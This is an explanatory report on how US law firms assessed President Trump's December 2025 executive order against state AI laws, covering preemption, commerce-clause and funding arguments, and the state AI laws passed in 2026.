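# How law firms judged Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, and what followed

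## The order and the state laws it was aimed at

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14365*, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In it, he directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws by suing states, withholding federal money from them and looking for federal rules that could override their laws. Within days, large American law firms were publishing notes to clients about the order, and several doubted that its legal theories would hold up in court.

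The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute at the time, and states had been passing their own laws. In *White House executive order moves to restrict state AI legislation* (2025), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte reported that 38 states had passed more than 100 AI laws in 2025 alone. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 136 new laws out of more than 1,000 bills. It judged that only a handful placed broad duties on companies that build or use AI. Most of the rest dealt with deepfakes, fraud or the government's own use of AI, or imposed no mandate.

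### Two attempts in Congress and a leaked draft

The first plan was to stop state AI laws by statute. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on them as part of Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium's Senate backers tied it to federal broadband grants, so states that enforced their AI laws risked losing the money. Microsoft and Meta made the measure a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it. The opposition was broader, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said it included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general in the committee's statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

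Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium that would have spared some state laws. The deal collapsed during the final round of voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

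In the autumn, Republican leaders tried again with the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On 2 December, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

By then a draft executive order had been circulating for two weeks. Axios described it on 19 November in *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025), and the AI news site Transformer published the full text in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. MultiState suspected that the White House meant to use the draft as leverage to get preemption into the defence bill. The timing fits that reading. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Challenging State AI Laws* (2025), by the Paul Hastings lawyers Ghavi, Glucksman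 and Katsuki, reports that the order was on pause while the House made its last attempt. Trump signed a revised version soon after that attempt failed.

### What Trump ordered

Section 1 of the order gives three reasons for it: fifty separate regimes make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups; some state laws push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some reach beyond the state's borders. The rest of the order consists almost entirely of tasks for named officials. Several of these tasks depend on the Commerce list, an evaluation in which the Secretary of Commerce had to name "onerous" state AI laws.

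| Section | Who had to act | Task | Deadline | Role of the Commerce list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up a task force to sue over state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | A source of targets, but not the only one |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish the Commerce list | 11 March 2026 | – |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice on leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | States with listed laws lose eligibility |
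| 5(b) | All agencies | Review discretionary grants | None | Listed laws count, along with others |
| 6 | Chairman, Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the list appears | The list starts the clock |
| 7 | Chairman, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on AI and deception | 11 March 2026 | None |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft legislation for Congress | None | None |

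The "sole responsibility" of the AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department unit, is to challenge state AI laws. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. The first ground refers to the Dormant Commerce Clause, the court-made rule that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it far beyond the local benefit. Transformer noticed that this part of the draft closely resembled an argument that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. Trump's final text narrowed the task force's mission slightly, from state AI laws in general in the draft, as transcribed in *Rumored Trump EO*, to those inconsistent with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

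The order does not define "onerous", which left Commerce a good deal of discretion. At a minimum, Commerce had to list laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. It could also use the evaluation to name state laws it approved of.

Section 5(a) threatens states' funding under the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, or BEAD, through which the federal government pays states to extend internet access. The threat covers only non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid for building networks. Ghavi and colleagues put the amount at risk at $42 billion, which is the size of the whole programme. Gibson Dunn, in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), put it at about $20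 billion across all states, which matches the text of the order better. Section 5(b) is vaguer and potentially larger. It directs every agency to work out whether it could make discretionary grants conditional on a state not passing a conflicting AI law or, if the state already has one, on a binding promise not to enforce it while the grant runs.

The FCC, which regulates telecommunications, was to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Some firms, including McDermott Will & Schulte, described its deadline simply as 90 days, but in the White House text the 90 days run from publication of the Commerce list. If Commerce had published the list on 11 March, the FCC would have had until 9 June. Without a list, the FCC had no deadline and the broadband notice had no states to exclude.

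Section 7 relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces. If a state forbids discriminatory results, a company might adjust its hiring model to comply. According to Gibson Dunn, the order treats the unadjusted recommendation as the "truthful" one and the adjusted one as misleading to the customer, so a state law that requires the adjustment conflicts with the federal ban. The FTC's statement had to explain when state laws create this conflict.

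Section 8, on the legislative proposal, is the only part of the order with exemptions. Its drafters could not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (general permitting reforms aside), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and the administration could exempt further topics. The November draft had none of these exemptions, and Gibson Dunn attributed the change to pressure from Republican-controlled states such as Florida. The exemptions bind only the people writing the proposal for Congress. Nothing in sections 3 to 5 stops the task force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from listing one, so Ghavi and colleagues overstated the protection when they described the final text as expressly prohibiting preemption of the exempt laws.

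### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

Preemption is the displacement of a state law by a valid federal statute, or by a regulation that an agency makes under authority delegated by Congress. It is based on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two forms. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. In implied preemption, judges infer that federal law overrides state law, either because federal regulation fills the whole field or because the two laws conflict. A conflict exists when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Under both forms, courts look for the purpose of Congress. LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land* notes that a federal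 law on the same subject supersedes a state law only if Congress meant it to.

A president's policy preference has no place in that scheme. MultiState compared the order to a memo from the head of the executive branch telling agencies how to carry out existing laws. Crowell & Moring, in *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025), likewise wrote that the order lacks the force of law and does not execute itself. Trump could tell the Justice Department to sue and the FCC to open a proceeding. But only a judge could strike a state law down in such a suit, and the FCC can preempt state law only as far as its statute allows. The order also requires agencies to stay within "applicable law". Every state AI law was therefore as enforceable on 12 December as it had been on the 10th, and Ghavi and colleagues advised companies to keep complying.

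### Colorado, California and New York

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covers "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision about people or are a substantial factor in one. The National Law Review lists the fields: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Developers of these systems, and businesses that deploy them, must use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The statute defines this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because they belong to a protected group. Trump's order quotes the phrase without the word "unlawful", which makes the duty sound broader than it is.

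A company is presumed to have used reasonable care if it follows the steps listed in the legislature's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer gives its customers the documentation they need to assess the system. A deployer runs a risk management programme, completes an impact assessment and reviews the system every year. It also notifies the people it makes decisions about and lets them correct wrong data and appeal adverse decisions, with human review where feasible. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act.

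Polis had expressed reservations publicly when he signed the law. In August 2025, after legislators failed to agree on substantive changes, he approved delaying its effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, as Greenberg Traurig reported in *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). MultiState wrote in December that few people expected the law to take effect as written, and the legislature replaced it in 2026.

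California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a frontier AI law, meaning one that places safety, transparency or incident-reporting duties on developers of the most capable models. It does not address hiring or lending. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Government Technology describes its core as safety disclosure requirements and whistleblower protections. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Newsom had vetoed a predecessor in 2024. The sponsor then worked with that bill's opponents, and according to MultiState, most of the major developers ended up supporting the new bill or staying neutral.

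That history contrasts with the leaked draft, in which the White House called SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Mintz told clients in *Federal Preemption in AI Governance* (2025), of 21 November, that the draft apparently named both SB 53 and Colorado's act. The final order omits the passage on California and names only Colorado. Ghavi and colleagues report that, in an interview the day after the signing, Sacks called Colorado's act "probably the most excessive" and was unsure whether the Justice Department would challenge California or New York. The deletion gave SB 53 no legal protection, though. The law consists largely of compelled disclosure, which makes it an obvious candidate for the First Amendment category in section 4, and the Paul Hastings lawyers still put it among the laws they thought vulnerable.

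New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, also a frontier AI law, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it when Trump signed his order on 11 December. That day she sent back a rewrite almost identical to SB 53, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, as Route Fifty reported in *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and Hochul signed the act on 19 December. Morrison Foerster cautioned in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* that the enacted text did not yet include the agreed changes. A bill to make them followed on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

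Under the agreed version, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred; California allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the developers. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

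DLA Piper wondered whether Hochul's rewrite was already a case of a state backing down because of the order. The timing makes this possible, but Hochul still signed the bill eight days into the new federal policy, and she gave a different reason for the rewrite. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

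### Client alerts and session previews

A client alert is a short public note that a law firm's partners and associates write quickly to explain a legal development to clients. WilmerHale's *White House Issues "One Rule" Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) came out the day after the signing, and DLA Piper, Gibson Dunn, Paul Hastings and McDermott Will & Schulte had all published by 16 December, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Firms let anyone read their alerts for free because the alerts also help them find work. Gibson Dunn labelled its alert "Attorney Advertising", disclaimed any legal advice or opinion on specific facts, and invited readers to a webinar. HWG's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (Bonner, Aqua and Tate, 2025) included a similar disclaimer. A partner's statement in an alert that a lawsuit is "unlikely" to succeed is not a formal opinion from the firm that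 a client could rely on.

The law firms also have interests. WilmerHale says it works regularly with AI developers, testers and deployers, and many such companies would be glad to be rid of state AI laws. A firm writing to please them might have overstated the order's chances. The firms mostly did not, which is a reason to take their doubts seriously. But telling clients to keep complying is also the safe advice for a firm to give, since a client that stops complying and is then fined will remember who advised it. Firms are also paid to help companies comply with many different state laws.

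Session previews, published around the start of the year, forecast what state legislatures will take up. Law firms write them, as do government-affairs firms such as MultiState, whose newsletter goes to people who deal with state governments for a living. Demand for bill tracking rises with the number of bills, so these previews may lean towards predicting a busy session.

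## December 2025: why the firms expected the order to fail in court

The firms generally expected the order to fail in court, but some were surer than others. Gibson Dunn was the most certain of the large firms. Its lawyers thought the planned lawsuits, the funding threats and the agency proceedings were each unlikely to work. Latham & Watkins was more cautious, writing in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (2025) that the government's arguments did not seem to offer "an obvious path to victory". WilmerHale set out the states' probable arguments and left the outcome open. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2025) of Jones Walker were the bluntest, suggesting in *Executive Overreach or Innovation Savior?* that the order might be "DOA", or dead on arrival.

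### Nothing for the state laws to conflict with

The order does not name a federal law that could convincingly support a preemption suit. Gibson Dunn had already concluded that no federal regime was likely to support one against the main laws in Colorado or California.

In a March 2026 analysis, Ropes & Gray thought the government would most likely argue that state laws stand in the way of federal objectives. But the objectives that count are those of Congress, which had twice declined to preempt state AI laws, and a court could take that as a sign that Congress was content to let states regulate. The order itself does not help the government's argument, because calling for a national standard implies that none exists. Lee and colleagues pointed to *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). In that case, the Supreme Court refused to let the Justice Department use the federal Controlled Substances Act against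 physician-assisted suicide, which Oregon allowed, because Congress had not clearly authorised the department to do so.

Bullock (2025), writing for the Institute for Law & AI rather than a law firm, argued in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that any company facing heavy costs under a preempted state law could have sued already, without waiting for the Justice Department. He knew of no such suit against the best-known AI laws. The lack of suits is decent but not strong evidence that those laws are not preempted, because Colorado's act was not yet in force and a company that sues a state official before a law is enforced has to show a credible threat of enforcement.

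### The Dormant Commerce Clause after the pork case

With no statute to rely on, the task force would have to base its arguments on the Constitution. Several firms expected it to lead with the Dormant Commerce Clause and thought *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) would be an obstacle. In that case, out-of-state producers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs bred in confined stalls, wherever the farm was. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

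The doctrine mainly bars discrimination, and Gibson Dunn found no evidence that the main AI laws favour a state's own businesses on their face, by design or in effect. These laws mostly govern how businesses deal with the state's own residents. The law firm MBHB went further in *The Viability of Trump's AI Executive Order*, reading *Ross* to mean that the task force would probably have to show that a state law was protectionist at its core before a court would strike it down.

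Even-handed laws face only the burden test, which comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and requires a "clearly excessive" burden. *Pike* concerned an Arizona rule on packing cantaloupes in which the state had only a slight interest. The pork producers in *Ross* alleged a much larger burden, with added costs of more than $13 a pig, or 9.2%, and $290 million to $348 million for the industry. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that farmers could convert all their production, keep a separate line for California or stop selling there, and that many could pass on part of the cost to consumers.

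The government could similarly argue that a rule on a model's outputs in one state burdens the work of building the model in another. Gibson Dunn thought this argument was unlikely to succeed after *Ross*. For the same reason, its lawyers did not expect the Justice Department to win preliminary injunctions, which block enforcement of a law while a case is pending.

### Both tests applied to SB 53

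SB 53 passes the discrimination test because it does not favor Californian developers. Its disclosure duties apply to large developers wherever they are based, and Californian companies bear much of the cost, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco.

Under the burden test, the law's burden is that developers must write and publish a document and report incidents to the state. No developer needs a separate model for California, because the law requires disclosure and does not regulate the model's outputs. According to Bullock, every frontier developer already writes and publishes such safety protocols, so the extra burden is small. The claimed benefit is protection against catastrophic harm, and in *Pike* the Court specified that the case did not involve safety legislation, a field where it had long accepted local rules.

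The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that laws such as New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock answers that this is a policy judgment, and that a federal court is unlikely to substitute its own judgment for a legislature's. A burden claim against SB 53 would probably fail.

The law does have a weakness. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo written for an industry group nine days before the signing, says states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within the state, as distinct from development work done elsewhere. Its example of a vulnerable law is one in which North Dakota regulates how developers anywhere build AI because the state wants AI to be safe. A developer with all its staff in Texas could make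 a similar complaint about SB 53, since the risk management it must disclose happens in Texas. California would reply that a catastrophe would reach beyond Texas, and the memo accepts that significant effects inside a state may be enough to justify its regulation.

The First Amendment is probably a greater threat to a disclosure law, but the firms wrote less about it. MBHB expected disclosure duties to survive under *Zauderer* (1985), which lets states require companies to publish factual, uncontroversial information for a good reason, such as preventing deception. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) was less sure, and expected early litigation to depend on whether courts would consider the required disclosures factual and uncontroversial. A company's assessment of catastrophic risk, for example, may not count as uncontroversial.

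### The government's best argument

Six of the nine justices in *Ross* declined to abandon the *Pike* test. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett wanted to drop it, partly because judges have no common scale for weighing financial costs against moral benefits. Four of the six who kept the test (Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson) would have let the pork producers' burden claim go ahead.

AI might also suit the test better than pork does. WilmerHale expected the task force to call AI products "borderless" and argue that they are so hard to confine to one state that national providers end up designing for the strictest state. The Supreme Court has accepted this kind of reasoning before. *Eliminating State Law "Obstruction" of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog post on the leaked draft, cites *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), in which a state limit on train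 length meant a railway had to either break up its trains at the state line or run short ones everywhere. In *Ross*, Roberts and the three justices who joined him disagreed that such cases apply only to transport.

Arnold & Porter thought the laws most vulnerable to legal challenge were those a company cannot avoid by leaving the state's market or making a separate version for it. Laws covering open-source models may be an example, because a developer that lets anyone download a model has little control over where people use it. The firm wrote in its memo that the outcome for free products was unclear.

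The argument is much weaker for a hosted service such as a chatbot, because providers can estimate a user's location from the IP address. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains why this matters through two cases. In *Pataki*, a federal judge struck down a New York law on online adult material because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law in *Paxton* and acknowledged that the internet had changed. *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so it helps the states only by analogy. Even Arnold & Porter, writing for the industry, considered a burden claim "relatively unlikely to succeed" where companies can separate their markets.

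Even if a developer can tell where a user is, it may have to build one state's rule into the model everyone uses. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the key question would be whether it has to do that or can configure its system for that state alone. A notice or an output filter can vary by state far more easily than a training method can. Ghavi and colleagues at Paul Hastings called the strength of the commerce argument "difficult to predict", because courts have wide discretion in weighing burdens against benefits. For laws that regulate training, that seems a fairer forecast than Gibson Dunn's. But the pork producers made a similar complaint and lost, even though Kavanaugh agreed with them that separating pigs by destination was "practically all but impossible".

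### Whether the federal government could sue at all

WilmerHale raised the problem of standing, which would come up before any of these issues. A plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury of its own, and the usual plaintiff in a Dormant Commerce Clause case is a company that is losing money. The Yale Journal on Regulation post says that no Supreme Court case came to mind in which the executive branch had brought such a claim, though it did not involve a systematic search. The post argues that courts should refuse to hear many such suits because the Constitution gives power over interstate commerce to Congress, not the president.

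The government has a stronger position on preemption claims. Ropes & Gray noted that the government has recently sued Texas and Iowa over immigration laws and Missouri over a gun law, and that courts usually defer to it on standing in such cases. They might scrutinize its standing more closely in an AI case because there is no national standard. To avoid the standing problem, a company could sue a state official before enforcement began, or raise preemption as a defence afterwards, and the Justice Department could then appear in support.

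*DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) reports that the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado in 2026, with a claim under the Equal Protection Clause. Twelve firms' alerts published between 12 and 17 December 2025 do not mention that clause. *What to Watch as White House Moves to Federalize AI Regulation* (Serafino, Stimers and colleagues, 2025) listed commerce, preemption and the First Amendment as grounds for lawsuits. Gibson Dunn treated commerce and preemption as the only likely grounds in practice. McDermott Will & Schulte came closest, predicting that the administration might give priority to challenging laws on algorithmic discrimination, but it did not mention an equal protection claim, which the order's catch-all ground for lawsuits allowed.

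### Conditions on federal money

The administration needs legal authority to make a grant conditional on a state's AI laws, though it does not need a court to strike those laws down first. Where Congress has set the criteria for a grant, the agency must follow them, and Gibson Dunn thought those criteria would often not cover a state's AI laws. Latham & Watkins agreed that a number of agencies might "have their hands tied".

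The Constitution also requires conditions on federal grants to relate to the purpose of the grant, under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). The order bases that connection on the claim that fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects. WilmerHale expected states to answer that rules on model training or catastrophic risk have no meaningful relationship to building networks, and Bullock found the order's argument hard to take seriously.

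The other constitutional limit is that the federal government may not coerce states. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid by threatening their existing Medicaid funding, a threat it called "a gun to the head". The federal government may still offer states an inducement.

Gibson Dunn also doubted that the roughly $20 billion in broadband money would sway many states, least of all California. That doubt is reasonable for California, but it weakens the coercion argument, because a court is unlikely to find that a sum too small to sway a state coerces it. States challenging the condition on the broadband money would therefore have to rely mainly on relatedness and on the statute.

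The broadband statute is less favorable to states than most of the alerts suggested. Bullock describes a promising precedent from November 2025, when a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Department of Transportation could not require grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. The judge found that the condition exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary and violated the Spending Clause. But Congress exempted broadband grant decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for the arbitrariness claim that WilmerHale thought courts might have to consider. A suit under the broadband statute succeeds only in cases of corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that withholding the money falls outside the statute, but Bullock calls this a narrow exception.

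He thought the funding section could affect state legislation more than any other part of the order, because a state can give in without going to court. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants. Smaller conservative states with large rural populations also need the broadband money more than California does. MBHB noted that several universities had already made concessions to keep their federal funding, and suggested that many states might likewise suspend enforcement of their AI laws. Gibson Dunn argued that the government would find little other money it could lawfully withhold. That may be right, but a state waiting years for a ruling would still be short of money in the meantime.

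### The two agencies

The FCC regulates telecommunications services, such as mobile phone service, and has only incidental power over "information services", the legal category for companies that generate, store or process information. Gibson Dunn classed AI providers as information services. A federal appeals court held in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the commission cannot preempt state law where it cannot regulate.

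The firm also checked the two provisions the FCC has considered using for preemption. Section 253 of the Communications Act covers state laws that prevent a company from offering telecommunications, while section 332 covers state control over mobile operators' prices and market entry. Neither fits a disclosure standard for AI models. Bullock notes that even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, called this route a "Quixotic exercise in futility".

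The FTC has clearer authority over deceptive conduct by AI companies, but Trump asked it only for a policy statement. Such a statement explains how an agency reads the law, but it lacks the force of law and, as Gibson Dunn pointed out, cannot preempt state laws. DLA Piper offered the most plausible version of the deception theory, in which a state law effectively requires a product to be untruthful to consumers.

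It is hard to find a state law that does this. Colorado's act forbade only "unlawful" discrimination, and Bullock saw nothing in it that dictated a false output. He added that even a false output need not be deceptive if the company tells consumers enough about it. As far as he could tell, the FTC had never used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Ropes & Gray also expected states to invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance.

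Companies still had reason to worry about the FTC's policy statement, because the agency uses such statements to guide its enforcement. Gibson Dunn warned of difficulties for companies that appeared to have adjusted a model to satisfy a state, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentioned investigations and sanctions. A supplier of hiring software could in theory face a penalty in Colorado if it left its model unchanged and an FTC investigation if it changed it.

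### Advice to companies, and a warning to states

Although the firms differed in confidence, they gave much the same advice, to keep complying with state AI laws. Gibson Dunn told businesses to "stay the course". Latham & Watkins told them to plan as if the order would not affect existing state laws in the short term, and Lee and colleagues warned that ignoring those laws could lead to millions in fines. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that companies list their obligations state by state. It noted that duties to test and document a system may be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than duties that affect what the system produces.

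Clark Hill sounded more alarmed. Its *What Does Trump's AI Executive Order Mean for Colorado's AI Act?* (2025) called the order an "existential threat" to the act, although the firm could identify no law or regulation in the order that would give it legal effect. These judgments are compatible because the act was already in political trouble in Colorado, and a threatened lawsuit could add to the pressure even if the legal case was weak. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise thought the order's most immediate effect might be to discourage enforcement, and DLA Piper thought some state officials might shelve or modify pending bills.

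States could try to end the uncertainty by challenging the order themselves. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, expected opposition from both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states, but did not know whether they would sue first or wait for the task force. Gibson Dunn warned that an early suit might fail despite the order's legal weaknesses, because courts hear only disputes that are ripe, meaning the harm has happened or is close enough to judge. Trump had mostly told agencies to act later, so the government could argue that the order had not yet affected any state. A definitive ruling might have to wait until an agency acted.

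## The 2026 legislative sessions: what the previews forecast and what states passed

Most state legislatures convened in January 2026, long before any court could rule on the order, so lawmakers had to decide for themselves how seriously to take it. Most firms expected them to keep legislating on AI.

Eight days after the signing, VanDruff and Gorecki (2025), in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, told Kelley Drye's clients that states showed "little appetite for retreat". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was still pursuing an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights". North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said that Congress should pass a national framework if it wanted one. On 17 December, nearly two dozen state attorneys general, two of them Republicans, warned the FCC that courts would strike down any attempt it made to preempt state AI laws. None of these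 officials sits in a legislature, so their statements were better evidence that states would defend their existing laws than that they would pass new ones. Latham & Watkins' advice to plan around existing state laws implied a similar view.

DLA Piper thought some officials might shelve or soften bills. It saw Governor Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act as a possible sign of a "narrowing path" for state regulation.

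The session previews of early 2026 mostly agreed with Kelley Drye. Baker Botts' *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* forecast "continued legislative momentum" and advised companies to build their compliance programmes around the strictest state law that applied to them. Zarelli, in *What to Expect in AI Regulation in 2026*, written for Ballard Spahr, expected both lawsuits over preemption and more state lawmaking. Teo, in *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook*, written for Mintz's affiliate ML Strategies, predicted "managed conflict", in which states would nominally keep their authority while federal agencies insisted that existing law was enough. The outlook also noted that Republican-led Florida and Texas were working on their own AI rules, so the dispute did not divide neatly by party.

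Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition*, from March, came closest to combining the two views. The firm thought the order could "chill state legislative action", but still predicted more bills on frontier models, chatbots used by minors, mental health and automated pricing. Legislators had already introduced some of these bills by then. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, had listed much the same topics for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). They found more than 60 chatbot bills in 30 states, while broad bills covering every industry had become even rarer than the year before.

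### The forecasts for Colorado, California and New York

The previews treated Colorado as the state most exposed to a federal lawsuit. Farmer (2026) of Wilson Elser reported in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* that the Justice Department was widely expected to sue Colorado first. Such a suit would test the administration's theory that a duty to reduce bias distorts a model's outputs. Farmer still gave the original effective date of Colorado's AI act. Baker Botts gave the postponed date and urged companies to start early on their impact assessments, which take months to prepare. The advice was prudent in January, but the legislature dropped the requirement when it replaced the act in May.

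Farmer considered California's SB 53 a possible target because of its disclosure duties, even though the final order left it out. She thought a sweeping challenge would be difficult because the law covers only frontier developers and catastrophic risks. She also named the state's privacy regulations on automated decisions as a possible target, because the White House had accused California, in its fact sheet on the order, of considering rules that would make AI companies "censor outputs".

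The forecasters expected New York to converge on California's approach. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan called this a "Sacramento effect", after California's capital, and saw it spreading. Legislators in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had introduced bills on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Most of these bills went beyond California's text, for example by requiring an outside auditor or plans to protect children.

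### More bills, and narrower laws

The session was busy, as forecast. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up advocacy group Engine, counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states. MultiState counted about 1,200 in all of 2025, according to Baker Botts.

The number of new laws did not rise with the number of bills. Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws by 1 July in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Brennen runs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counted 159 AI laws for all of 2025, while MultiState counted 136. Trackers evidently differ on what counts as an AI law, so only comparisons within one tracker mean much.

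State legislatures were most active on chatbots. In 2025, California and New York, both under Democratic control, had passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. By July 2026, 14 more states had passed companion-chatbot or similar laws, eight with a Republican governor and legislature and six with Democratic ones. Most of the laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human, along with safeguards on self-harm and on sexual content involving minors. Oregon's law lets individuals sue over violations. Republican-backed bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight.

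States passed 28 laws on data centres, almost the same number as the year before. For 15 years such laws had done little except grant tax breaks. But in 2026, Oklahoma required electricity companies to charge very large customers for the cost of serving them, Alabama created a review of large power contracts, and Idaho limited where data centres could buy cooling water. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on new data centres, but the governor vetoed it.

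Loeb & Loeb's predictions on health care and pricing also came true. At least six new laws restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Democratic Connecticut and Republican Nebraska both regulated automated pricing. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination fared worst, in what Brennen calls a "near total collapse". The main exception was in New York, where the Senate passed a bill resembling Colorado's original act and sent it to the Assembly in June.

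### Frontier AI laws in four states

| State | Measure | Signed | Main duties | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | S 8828, amending the RAISE Act | 27 March 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 (Public Act 26-15) | Late May 2026 | Protect whistleblowers; set up an internal reporting process | In stages from 1 October 2026 |
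| Illinois | SB 315 (Public Act 104-0538) | 6 July 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours; hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California | SB 813 and AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | None for developers as such; rules for organisations that assess or audit AI | SB 813 on 1 January 2027; auditor registry by 1 January 2029 |

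A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes. Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way after reportedly threatening to veto it or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a stalemate in which she presented her near-copy of SB 53 as her best offer. Legislators won the 72-hour deadline and the oversight office. They also got the wording changed so that developers must explain in detail how they "handle" risks, instead of how they "approach" them as in California's law.

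The sponsors gave up a ban on releasing unsafe models and a test that would have covered companies based on their spending on computing. The agreed version uses revenue instead, which leaves out well-funded developers with few sales.

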